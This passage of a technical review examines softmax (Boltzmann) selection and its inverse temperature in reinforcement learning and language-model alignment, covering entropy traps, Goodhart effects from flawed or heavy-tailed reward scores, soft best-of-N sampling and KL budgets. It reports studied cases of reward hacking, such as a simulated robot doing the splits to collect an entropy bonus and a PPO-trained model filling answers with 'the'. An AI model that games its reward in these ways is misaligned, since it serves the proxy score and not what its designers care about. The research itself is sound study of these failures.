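The improvement is clearest for the quadrotor. The vehicle results are weaker evidence because they vary so much between runs. SAC-AdaEnt kept most of SAC's performance in Hopper, though with more variation, and did about as well as SAC in Obstacle2D and Acrobot. Zhang and colleagues present SAC-AdaEnt only as a test of their explanation, because comparing the two sets of values at every state would be unrealistic with many action dimensions.

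### Actions that multiply the future

In some problems, a soft planner has no finite solution. Pitis considers amplifying actions, such as investments, which make later rewards count for more. In his example, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions in a single state. The safe action gives a reward of 10 and multiplies all later rewards by 0.5. The risky one gives a reward of −25 and multiplies them by 2.

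Always choosing the safe action is worth 20. Taking the risky action once and then playing safe is worth −25 + 2 × 20, or 15, so an ordinary maximiser never takes it. The soft value V of the state has to satisfy

V = (1/β) · ln[ exp(β(10 + 0.5V)) + exp(β(−25 + 2V)) ].

When β is below about 0.38, the right-hand side is larger than V for every value of V, so the estimate grows without limit. The entropy bonus raises V, which makes the risky action look better because that action doubles V, and this raises V again.

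Softmax over the ordinary values of 20 and 15 avoids this spiral. At β = 0.3, it takes the risky action 18% of the time and earns about 16 on average. But it also has a threshold, at β = 0.14. Below that, it takes the risky action more than a third of the time, the average weight on rewards grows with each step, and its expected losses grow without limit.

Pitis shows that the soft planner's problem disappears if the distant future eventually stops mattering under every policy. The example breaks this condition, because an agent that always takes the risky action gives ever more weight to the future. The problem also can't arise when every discount factor is below 1, as in most applications.

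### Random choice without an entropy reward

An agent can choose at random and still avoid entropy traps if it applies softmax to ordinary values instead of soft ones. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* gives an example with a chain of ten states. The agent can leave at once for a reward of 0.9 or move along the chain, where the reward for leaving shrinks at each step and the last state gives a reward of 0.5. At β = 1, the soft value of moving on is 2.74 because it counts all the later choices, so a soft planner recommends moving on. A search that samples its moves by softmax but stores ordinary values eventually recommends leaving at once, whatever the temperature.

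In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) tested a similar change to SAC, called SACLite. It still favours random actions when it updates its policy, but leaves entropy out of the values it learns. One of their tasks penalises the agent by 0.05 per step until it reaches the end of a short chain. With a fixed entropy weight of 0.2, SAC can get an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so it gains by never finishing. In a walking task, a SAC robot did the splits and stayed on the ground, collecting the bonus until time ran out. SACLite avoided both failures.

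SACLite also kept the robustness that people credit to the entropy reward, at least in a small test. Yu and colleagues recreated Eysenbach and Levine's navigation task and added the new obstacle after training. Over 500 runs, SACLite's average return was 9.68 and SAC's was 9.46. Six tasks limited how often a robot could break a safety rule. SACLite met the limit by the end of training in all six, while SAC had trouble in two.

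Without the entropy reward, an agent that chooses actions by softmax still makes mistakes, though. Suppose a robot has to make 20 delicate moves in a row. At each one, a tenth of the available actions work and any other reduces the total reward by 5. Softmax over the correct values at β = 1 gets each move wrong 5.7% of the time, so the robot makes at least one mistake on 69% of runs. At β = 2 it does so on 0.8% of runs, and with argmax it makes no mistakes.

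A Boltzmann-rational agent calculates its values as if its later choices will be perfect, so it doesn't allow for these mistakes when it plans. If a safe detour lowers the return by 3, the agent at β = 1 still chooses the delicate route 95% of the time, although its mistakes there will lower the return by 5.7 on average.

SACLite learns its values from its own random behaviour, so they include the effects of its mistakes. An agent with such values would choose the delicate route only 6% of the time. Massiani and colleagues mention a textbook case of the same effect. An ε-greedy agent that learned from its own random steps kept away from a cliff, while one that assumed perfect later choices learned to walk along the edge. One drawback, which Asadi and Littman found, is that values that allow for the agent's own softmax choices may not be unique without an entropy term.

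## Whether softness limits the exploitation of a flawed score

Defenders of softmin mainly want protection against a wrong score. Whether softmin provides it depends on how true value, meaning what the designers care about, changes as β rises. The average proxy score, which the agent can compute, always improves with β, but true value may either improve too or peak and then fall.

Most work on this question uses rewards, so let R(a) be an action's proxy reward and V(a) its true value, with higher better for both. The policy draws action a with probability proportional to π0(a)exp(βR(a)). The argument that showed the expected loss falling at the rate Var(L) now gives the rate of change of the average true value V̄:

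dV̄/dβ = Cov(V, R).

The covariance, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, is positive when actions with above-average proxy rewards also tend to have above-average true value. If the proxy reward is correct, the covariance is a variance, so true value never falls.

Suppose an agent chooses among 100 actions, starting from a uniform distribution. Ninety-nine have correct proxy rewards: 33 are worth 0, 33 are worth 0.5 and 33 are worth 1. The last has a proxy reward of 1.5 but does harm. The table gives the average true value for a harm of 2 and a harm of 20.

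| β | Chance of the harmful action | Average proxy reward | True value, harm of 2 | True value, harm of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 5.2% | 0.82 | 0.64 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 16% | 1.02 | 0.45 | −2.48 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.41 | −1.45 | −16.2 |
| infinite (argmax) | 100% | 1.50 | −2 | −20 |

With a harm of 2, true value peaks near β = 2, because up to that point the agent gains more from avoiding the worthless actions than it loses to the harmful one. With a harm of 20, true value falls as soon as β rises above 0. If the harm is above about 16, no positive β does better than a uniform draw. Softmax beats argmax at every finite β in both columns, but the best β depends on the size of a harm that the designer doesn't know about.

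Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways true reward can change as optimisation gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall ("reward hacking"), or fall and then rise ("reward grokking"). They present a theorem that any bounded true reward changes direction at most once.

The single-peak result does not always hold. Suppose four answers have proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, true values of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and reference probabilities in the ratio 1 : 10⁻² : 10⁻⁶ : 10⁻¹². The average true value rises from 0.01 at β = 0 to 0.83 at β = 7, falls to 0.17 at β = 11.5, then rises towards 1 as β grows further. The result does hold if true value rises and then falls as the proxy reward increases, which is the usual picture of a proxy that works until an agent optimises it too hard.

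### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

How far true value can fall depends on how often the score makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as R = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−ct). A power law such as 1/t³ is heavy-tailed, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

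Kwa and colleagues study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which ideally produces softmax with a reference distribution, where 1/β is the weight of the KL penalty. They prove that if V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

The softmax weight exp(β(V + X)) equals exp(βV) times exp(βX), so if the error X is independent of the true value V, it has no effect on the distribution of V, and the policy achieves the same true value as it would with a perfect score. For example, if V and X are normally distributed with standard deviations of 2 and 1, raising β from 0 to 1 raises the average proxy reward by 5 and the average true value by 4. Independent errors therefore make the proxy reward overstate the true value, but they are not a reason to keep β low.

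When the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can earn a very large proxy reward while staying close to the reference policy. Suppose the reference exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t³. A policy can raise the chance of exceeding one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 1 in 10,000 and otherwise behave as before. This adds at least 100 to its average proxy reward, but its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.003 nats. If the tail were exp(−t) instead, raising the chance to the same level would produce a divergence of about 100 nats.

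Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. If true value is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence allows only a tiny improvement in it, so these policies do essentially no better than the reference. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

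Lowering β doesn't help when the score R has a heavy upper tail under the reference. The normalising constant Z in the softmax formula is the average of exp(βR) under the reference, which is then infinite for every positive β, so the formula defines no policy. An exponential tail exp(−ct) is a borderline case, in which the policy exists only for β below c.

A real agent has finitely many actions, so it can always compute the formula, but the softness disappears when the rewards are heavy-tailed. If an agent draws 1,000 actions from the 1/t³ distribution, its two highest rewards differ by about 4.5 on average. With a million draws the average gap is about 45, and at β = 1 a policy with that gap almost never picks the action with the second-highest reward. It is argmax in practice, and the reward of the action it picks is very probably an error.

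Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that, like a quantilizer, draws at random from all actions above a reward threshold. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to the reference average as the threshold rises. Extreme quantilization is then no better than the reference on average, but also no worse.

### What bounding the score changes

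If the designer limits all proxy rewards to a fixed range, Z is finite and the softmax policy exists at every β. No action can then become more than exp(β × range) times likelier. Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

The simplest way to do this is clipping, which replaces every reward above a cap c with c. A score far above c then brings no more advantage than a score of c. As β grows, the policy approaches the reference distribution restricted to actions that score at least c, which is a quantilizer.

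The cap also hides real differences. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, it has no incentive to limit the size of a huge loss. The designer also has to cap each reward separately. Capping only the average makes matters worse, because a policy can reach the cap through rare, enormous errors and then gains nothing by improving its ordinary behaviour.

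### The tails of real reward models

A reward model is a network trained to score answers as people would. Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the reward distributions of two open models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and gave Starling another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's rewards looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the Llama text. The results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous.

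They also searched for inputs that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats to Llama's KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. However, no search can cover all possible inputs, so heavier tails could exist among untested inputs.

Light tails don't guarantee good results, because the theorem also needs the errors to be independent of true value. Earlier experiments by Gao and others found that true reward falls when developers optimise too hard against reward models. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and value explains this. In one of their examples, true value V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is wrong only when V is between −1 and 1. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every value of V, but nearly all the highest scores come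 from large errors on answers in this range. True value therefore can't rise much above 1, however strong the optimisation is.

They tested the effect of heavy tails using artificial errors. They drew up to 65,536 pairs of V and X, kept the pair with the highest sum, and recorded its V. With normal errors, V kept rising with more draws. With lognormal or Student-t errors, V rose at first but began to fall after roughly 100 to 1,000 draws in five of six cases. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, V never rose clearly above zero.

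Kwa and colleagues also trained Pythia 1B with PPO on a reward that included a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". They used a KL penalty that adjusted automatically to keep the divergence near a target. The model first wrote reasonable text with a few extra uses of "the", but later filled its answers with the word as the proxy reward passed one billion. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

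### Choosing among a language model's answers

Many developers use a reward model without any further training of the language model. In best-of-N, a program draws N answers from the language model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. Soft best-of-N instead draws one of the N at random, by softmax on the scores:

p(i) = exp(βR(yᵢ)) / Σ exp(βR(yⱼ))

where y₁ to y_N are the answers. At β = 0 this amounts to sampling from the language model, and as β grows it becomes ordinary best-of-N. The language model therefore serves as the reference distribution, and no one has to write down its probabilities.

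With finite N, this only approximates softmax over all possible answers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that if scores run from 0 to 1, the KL divergence of the approximation from the exact policy is at most

sinh²(β/2) / N.

The 1/N rate is the best possible in general. To guarantee a divergence below 0.1, the program needs about 370 answers at β = 5 and about 55,000 at β = 10.

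A small N also limits how far the program can exploit the score. No answer can become more than N times as likely as under the language model, because it can win only if it is among the N answers drawn. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, derive a limit that combines N and β. For scores from 0 to 1, no answer becomes more than

N / (1 + (N − 1)exp(−β))

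times as likely, and the KL divergence from the language model is at most the logarithm of this factor. At N = 256, the factor is 7.2 for β = 2 and 236 for β = 8. As β grows it approaches 256, so even hard best-of-N is softer than argmax over everything the model could write.

### Why more answers can make things worse

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the top score. The chance of returning a bad answer is 1% with best-of-10, 10% with best-of-100 and 63% with best-of-1,000.

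Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can indeed get worse once N passes a critical size. They also show that no selection method can fully overcome errors in the reward model. Their measure of coverage, C, is large when the language model rarely writes good answers. If the best answer has a probability of 1%, for example, C is 100. For any selection method, there is a problem in which its true reward falls short of the best by at least

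¼ · √(C × average squared error).

With C = 100 and an average squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.25.

In one test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N with an OpenAssistant reward model first rose with N and then fell. An alternative algorithm that penalises χ² divergence instead of KL divergence did not show this decline. Under the χ² penalty, an answer's probability, relative to the probability the language model gives it, rises linearly with its score above a cut-off, so a very high score brings much less advantage than under softmax. This suggests that the exponential in softmax may not be the best way to soften a choice when the scores are unreliable.

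Soft selection also limits the damage from large N. Suppose the program converts each score to a percentile between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means the answer scores higher than 90% of the language model's answers. If the bad answers in the example are the top-scoring 0.1%, soft selection at β = 10 returns a bad answer about 1% of the time, however large N is.

Drawing fewer answers has the same effect, though, since best-of-10 also returns a bad answer 1% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues show a closer match with best-of-Poisson, a method that draws a random number of answers, one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution, and always returns the one with the highest score. When scores are percentiles, its KL divergence from the language model is at most 0.007 nats more than that of the exact softmax policy with the same average score. Hard selection from a random number of answers can therefore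 give almost exactly the same result as softmax.

The two methods differ more when there are only a few distinct answers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three answers, which have probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 gets an average score of 0.42 at a KL divergence of 1.23 nats, while exact softmax gets the same average at 0.76 nats.

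### How the error and β enter the regret

Aminian and colleagues bound the regret of soft best-of-N, meaning how far its true reward falls short of the best answer's. They use percentile scores for both the proxy and the true reward. The bound has three terms:

- The first is √ε · (√C₁ + √C₂), where C₁ and C₂ are one over the language model's chance of writing a top answer by the proxy score and by the true reward.
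- The second shrinks towards zero as N grows.
- The third is ln(C₂)/β, the price of sometimes picking a lower-scored answer.

The quantity ε is an average of the squared error that gives large errors more weight as β rises. At β = 0 it is the ordinary average, and as β goes to infinity it becomes the largest squared error on any answer. Lowering β therefore makes the first term smaller and the third larger. Hard best-of-N has the better bound if the score has no errors, but some finite β may have a better one if the score is wrong on rare answers.

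Aminian and colleagues illustrate this with answers that are either right or wrong, where the language model writes a right one 5% of the time and N is 256. When the proxy misjudges 5% of answers, the bound on regret is lowest at β = 1.9, at about 5.2, compared with 9.3 for hard selection. When it misjudges half of them, the bound is lowest at β = 4.1, where it is barely below 9.3. But true reward lies between 0 and 1 here, so regret can't exceed 1 and all of these bounds are too loose to show that soft selection has less actual regret. The example only shows how the bound behaves.

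### Experiments with imperfect reward models

Aminian and colleagues also compared hard and soft selection. Olmo-2 1B answered prompts designed to elicit harmful text, with N up to 256, and GPT-4o scored the selected answers for harmlessness from 0 to 1. With a strong reward model, ArmoRM 8B, harmlessness reached about 0.85. With a weaker one, Beaver 7B, hard best-of-N got worse at large N, and soft selection reduced the decline. But all the scores with the weaker model lay between about 0.48 and 0.52, so softening gained a few hundredths at most. Using the stronger reward model improved harmlessness far more than any choice of β did.

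Aminian and colleagues also ran the χ² method of Huang and colleagues on the same task and found that it performed about as well as soft best-of-N. They prefer soft best-of-N because it is simpler to implement and tune.

Khalaf and colleagues gave a clearer example by constructing the error themselves. They generated 60,000 answers to one summarising prompt with Pythia-1.4B and used another Pythia model's scores as the proxy reward. They set the true reward equal to the proxy for most answers, but made it fall as the proxy rose among the top-scored ones. When only the top 5% were affected, soft selection with the best β gave about 10% more true reward than hard best-of-N from N ≈ 50 onwards. At that N, hard best-of-N picks an answer from the affected 5% about 92% of the time.

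A more realistic test used small Pythia reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. A larger reward model labelled the comparisons, and its scores were treated as the true reward. Some training sets had 25% of their labels wrong. Each small model then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where hard selection made true reward rise and then fall, soft selection with the right β reached the peak without the fall, but so did hard selection with the right N. In runs where selecting for a higher proxy score always lowered true reward, the best β was zero, which means ignoring the score.

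These results compare hard selection with softmin at the best β, and finding that β requires some true rewards. They show that a suitable β exists, but not that a designer who picks β without true rewards will do better than with hard selection.

### Where softening did not help

Soft selection changes two things at once. It reduces the weight of the score compared with the language model's own preferences, and it makes the choice random. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, separate the two by drawing answer y with probability proportional to

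p(y)^α · exp(βR(y))

where p(y) is the language model's probability for the answer. Raising α and β together makes the choice less random without changing the balance between the model and the score.

They tested this on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and an artificial score that favoured the right option at a rate they could set. Sampling from the model alone gave 63.4% accuracy, and always taking its most likely option gave 66.1%. Choosing by the score alone gave an accuracy equal to the rate they had set. Combining the model and the score, with α and β fitted on 200 questions, was generally more accurate than using either alone.

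With α fixed at 1 and β required to be at least zero, the best β fell to zero once the score's accuracy was 40% or less, which is roughly what guessing achieves on these questions. When β could be negative, accuracy rose again for very bad scores, because a score that is usually wrong helps rule out options.

An example shows that the benefit comes from the weighting, not the randomness. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the first a probability of 70% and the second 30%. An independent score that is right 80% of the time favours the second. The correct weight for the score is β = ln 4, which raises the second option's probability to 63%. If these probabilities are accurate, always choosing the second option is right 63% of the time, while sampling from them is right only 53% of the time.

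Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K. Four small language models each rated up to 200 candidate answers by how likely they found them. The researchers corrected the weight of each model's rating using 200 problems with known answers. Always taking the answer with the highest combined score was then more accurate than sampling from the softmax of the same scores, except when the strongest model, Phi-3.5-mini, wrote the candidates. In that case, all the methods came within a few percentage points of one another.

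### Decoding temperature is a different setting

A language model's decoding temperature applies the softmin formula to the loss −ln p, where p is the model's own probability for each possible next token. A decoding temperature of t corresponds to an inverse temperature of 1/t, so it raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to one. This loss includes no separate judgement of whether the answer is safe or useful.

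Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability 90% and a refusal with probability 10%, each a single token. At decoding temperature t = 1, the user gets the dangerous answer 90% of the time. This rate approaches 100% as t approaches zero, and falls towards 50%, but never below it, as t rises. If a safety program scores the refusal 1 and the dangerous answer 0, softmax selection at β = 5 returns the refusal 94% of the time. If the program swaps the scores, selection returns the dangerous answer 99.9% of the time, while the effect of decoding temperature stays the same.

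Decoding temperature also acts on one token at a time, which can change how whole answers rank by probability. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) contrasts it with a global temperature, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and so keeps the ranking. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and then picks one of ten equally likely endings, and otherwise starts with token B, which has only one ending. The B answer is the most likely complete answer, at 40% against 6% for each A answer. At t = 0.5, token-by-token decoding produces the B answer 31% of the time, while a global temperature of 0.5 produces it 82% of the time.

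Slocum and colleagues found that the quality of text falls quickly when the decoding temperature goes above 1. At 1.4, a model asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor began to produce strings of non-words. Their training method, which acts like a global temperature, made the stories more varied with much less damage.

Training can also set a selection temperature. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, and the reference model finds both equally likely. Training on these preferences with a KL penalty of weight 0.1, which corresponds to β = 10, would in theory produce a model that gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time. The odds of 4 to 1 among people become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, in the model. Sampling from this model at a decoding temperature of 1 is still random, but training has already made the distribution almost as sharp as argmax.

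## Whether the inverse temperature can be set well

The effect of a given β depends on the units of the score, so no value of β is safe or unsafe in itself. If the warehouse program starts to report danger on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, a robot at β = 2 needs β = 0.02 to behave as before. If the designer leaves β at 2, the robot takes route A on almost every trip.

Pitis points out that an agent's choices reveal only the product of the inverse temperature β and the scale of its rewards. Similarly, when language models are trained on human feedback, doubling the reward scale has the same effect as halving the weight of the KL penalty, so developers who tune both settings test the same policies twice.

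One way to make the inverse temperature β easier to set is to give the score a fixed unit. Heitzig and Potham measure human power in bits, and their robot's odds of choosing one action over another depend on the difference in bits. If a delay reduces people's chances of reaching every goal by the same factor, each action's score falls by the same number of bits, so the robot's choice probabilities don't change. But even with a fixed unit, the size of any error in the score remains unknown. At β = 5, an error of 0.2 bits in the difference between two actions' scores doubles the odds between them, and an error of 2 bits multiplies the odds by 1,024.

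### How large an error a given β allows for

A value of β can be translated into a size of error. Eysenbach and Levine showed that softmax is the best reply to an opponent who may alter the rewards within a limited set. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe this set for policies that start from a reference distribution π0. If Δ(a) is the amount the opponent adds to the loss of action a, the permitted alterations are those for which

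Σ π0(a)exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1.

Within this set, the opponent can raise the expected loss by at most 1/β times the policy's KL divergence from π0. Softmin minimises the expected loss plus this maximum increase.

No single term in the sum can exceed 1, so the opponent can add at most ln(1/π0(a))/β to the loss of action a, and it can approach that limit only by greatly reducing the losses of the other actions. For four routes and a uniform π0, the limit is 0.69 at β = 2 and 0.14 at β = 10. To allow for a hidden loss of 1,000 on one route, β has to be below 0.0014. The robot then takes each route on about a quarter of its trips.

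### Fixing the odds between the best and worst actions

SatisfIA's rule, used earlier for the apple problem, sets β from the spread of the scores in the current state:

β = η / (Lmax − Lmin)

where the designer chooses η. This fixes the odds between the most and least likely actions at exp(η), not at η. For odds of 100 to 1, η has to be ln 100, or 4.6. A designer who entered 100 would get odds of about 3 × 10⁴³ to 1.

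This rule removes the problem of units. The exp(β × range) bound also means that each decision's expected hidden cost stays below exp(η) times that of a uniform draw, or 100 times at η = 4.6. With four routes, the limit is four times, because a uniform draw already takes each route a quarter of the time. With thousands of actions, the factor can approach 100 for one decision and a million over three.

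The rule allows for an error of at most ln|A|/η times the range of the scores, which is 30% of the range for four routes. It therefore works only if the errors are small compared with the differences between the scores, and this condition fails in two situations.

An outlier can make β too small. At η = 4.6, the robot takes the dangerous route D on 0.6% of trips. If the program adds a fifth route, past an open furnace, with a loss of 100, the range grows a hundredfold and β falls from 4.6 to 0.046. The robot then takes D on 24% of trips, and its expected loss rises from 0.07 to 0.65. Removing the furnace route before calculating the range would prevent this.

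The other case is a near-tie. If the four losses are 0, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, β rises to 460 and the robot again takes the best-scoring route 57% of the time and the worst 0.6%. Differences that small may be only error, but the rule treats them like the original ones. If all the scores are equal, the formula divides by zero. SatisfIA suggests the rule but reports no experiment testing it.

### Fixing the average entropy

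SAC usually sets its temperature to reach a target amount of randomness. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced this method in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) because the size of the rewards differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives the same reason for using it with diffusion policies.

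The agent maximises expected reward on condition that its average entropy H stays at or above a target H̄. The temperature α, which is 1/β, acts as the price of that condition. The program repeatedly adjusts α to reduce

J(α) = α · (H − H̄).

The method lowers α when the entropy is above the target and raises α when the entropy is below it. For the warehouse robot, a target of 0.61 gives β = 10, or β = 0.1 if the scores are 100 times larger.

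For a machine whose action consists of d numbers, the usual entropy target is −d, or −1 per number. If each number can range from −1 to 1, an entropy of −1 is that of a uniform draw from 18% of the range. The target does not account for errors in the reward.

Haarnoja and colleagues constrain the average entropy over states, not the entropy in each one, so that the agent can act randomly where the choice hardly matters and precisely where it does. As a side effect, the robot's choice among unchanged routes can depend on how often it faces other decisions. Suppose half of its decisions are among the original four routes and half are among the four nearly tied ones. A target of 1.0 then leads to β = 10. If near-ties come to make up 90% of its decisions, they alone supply nearly all the required entropy, and the same target leads to a β of about 255. The robot then takes route A every time it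 faces the original four.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the temperature this way in a method for agents that have to respect constraints, but still averages over stored experience with no extra weight for survival. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) proposes constraining the entropy of whole trajectories instead.

Researchers also disagree about the target. *FastDSAC* (2026) tested the standard value, −61, on a basketball task for a simulated humanoid with 61 joints. Some training runs got stuck at returns of about 300, and the average over three runs ended near 650. *FastDSAC* uses a target of 0 instead, which allows much more randomness. In *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2021) observe that SAC does poorly when actions are discrete, as in Atari games, and they change the target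 during training. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) also lowers the target over time, which makes the policy less random.

*SCOPE-RL* (2025) controls a language model's entropy indirectly, by sampling training answers at an altered temperature and using the bias this introduces into the updates.

These choices are meant to help the agent learn well. Haarnoja and colleagues compared SAC with other algorithms on simulated tasks, and automatic tuning worked about as well as a temperature chosen by hand for each task. They also trained a real four-legged robot on flat ground for about two hours. It could then walk on a slope, push through wooden blocks and go down steps. This is evidence of robustness, but they didn't report how a robot trained at another temperature, or without an entropy reward, did on the same terrain.

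The reward for the walking robot turned out to be incomplete. The robot often failed by pitching too far or by stretching its front legs under its body, so Haarnoja and colleagues added penalties for both rather than changing the temperature. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that safety-critical control may need a more conservative entropy target or a separate safety layer.

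### Fixing a KL budget

A designer with a trusted reference distribution can instead limit the policy's KL divergence from it and use the highest β that stays within the limit. Suppose the reference is the drivers' choices, with probabilities 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for routes A, B, C and D. A limit of 0.1 nats gives β ≈ 2.1. A limit of 0.5 nats gives β ≈ 12.4, and the robot then takes A on 36% of trips and B on 63%.

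Like an entropy target, a KL budget doesn't depend on the units of the score. It also limits the damage from one extreme scoring error, because β falls as the error grows. Suppose drivers take a harmful shortcut on one trip in 10,000, and an error gives that shortcut by far the best score. At a fixed β, the robot's chance of taking the shortcut approaches 100% as the error grows. With a KL budget of 0.5 nats, the chance never exceeds 8.6%.

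That is still 860 times the drivers' rate. If the shortcut does damage of 1,000, the expected damage per trip can rise from 0.1 to 86. Tightening the budget lowers the highest possible rate only slowly, to 2.3% at 0.1 nats and 0.4% at 0.01 nats. A KL budget can therefore keep expected damage low even if the score has large errors, but only if the harm is limited or extremely rare under the reference.

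KL budgets did not prevent failures in two experiments with flawed scores. Kwa and colleagues found answers full of "the", and Cohen and colleagues found empty chat messages. In both experiments, the budget allowed behaviour that was rare under the reference but scored well.

### A temperature for each state

Asadi and Littman wanted a temperature rule that would make learning stable. At a fixed β of 16.55, their SARSA agent's value estimates kept moving between two solutions. This happened because the average value of a softmax choice can change by more than the action values themselves. For example, if two actions are worth 0 and 2.4 at β = 1, raising the better one by 0.1, to 2.5, raises the average by 0.11, because the agent also starts to choose that action more often. Over repeated updates, small differences can grow instead of shrinking.

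To see how common the problem is, they generated 200 random decision problems with two to ten states and two to five actions. Planning with softmax averages failed to finish within 1,000 rounds in eight of them, and three had more than one solution. Their replacement, mellowmax, always finished. For n actions with values x₁ to xₙ, it is

mm(x) = (1/ω) · ln( (1/n) Σ exp(ωxᵢ) )

where ω sets how close the result is to the maximum. It always lies between the average and the maximum, and it never changes by more than the largest change in the values.

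The agent still needs a policy that matches this number. Asadi and Littman take the most random policy whose average value equals mm(x), which is softmax with a β that depends on the state. A root-finding program solves for β in

Σ exp(β(xᵢ − mm(x))) · (xᵢ − mm(x)) = 0.

The table compares the resulting β with those from two other rules. The entropy rule here applies to each state separately, unlike SAC's.

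| Losses of the available routes | Best-to-worst odds of 100 to 1 | Entropy of 0.61 | Mellowmax, ω = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 4.6 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 | 460 | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 100 | 0.046 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 0, 10, 50, 100 | 0.046 | 0.1 | 0.43 |

Mellowmax handles both the near-tie and the outlier sensibly, and it keeps the reward loss in any state below ln(n)/ω, or 0.14 for four routes at ω = 10. But the problem of units remains, because ω has to change with the scale of the scores. Mellowmax also keeps some randomness when the gaps are large. In the last row, the robot takes the second-best route on 1.4% of trips, although that route's loss is 10 units higher. Softmin with β fixed at 10 would almost never take it. The extra randomness is useful if the large gap is an error, but harmful if the gap is real.

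Asadi and Littman's other tests measured reward in two games where the reward was correctly specified. In a game where a taxi collects several passengers, mellowmax did about as well as ordinary softmax, and both did much better than ε-greedy. In a simulated moon landing, where a crash lost 100 points, mellowmax had a higher average return than softmax when each method used its best setting.

Heitzig and Potham chose softmax for their power-increasing robot partly for stability. A tiny error in the estimated values can switch the preferred action under ε-greedy choice, whereas a softmax policy changes gradually, at a rate limited by β. But they were unsure whether the robot's learning would always converge, and they leave the effects of β and the other parameters to future research.

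### Raising β with experience

An agent that is still learning has a reason to start with a low β and raise it as its estimates improve. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) studies this in bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly picks one of K actions and sees only that action's reward. The agent applies softmax to the actions' average rewards so far, with an inverse temperature that depends on the round t.

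If β rises too slowly, the agent keeps choosing bad actions after it has learned which they are. When the true averages of two actions differ by Δ, β has to grow about as fast as ln(tΔ²)/Δ to avoid this, where t is the round number. For Δ = 0.1, β has to reach about 92 by round one million.

If β rises too fast, the agent may give up on the best action after some bad luck. In one published example, one action always pays 0.5, while the other pays 1 slightly more than half the time and 0 otherwise. The better action may well pay nothing at first, so its average is 0. If β is 4 ln t, the agent tries it again in round t with a probability of about 1/t². If the average is still 0 after round 100, the chance that the agent tries the action again is at most 1%.

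Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a schedule that avoids both failures. It holds β at 1 for 16eK·ln(T)/Δ² rounds, where T is the total number of rounds, and then sets β to ln(tΔ²)/Δ. With two actions, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the first phase takes about 120,000 rounds. The designer has to know the gap and the number of rounds in advance, which is rarely possible. They write in their abstract that every monotone schedule performs badly, but this schedule is also monotone, since it never lowers β, and it does better because it uses this extra information.

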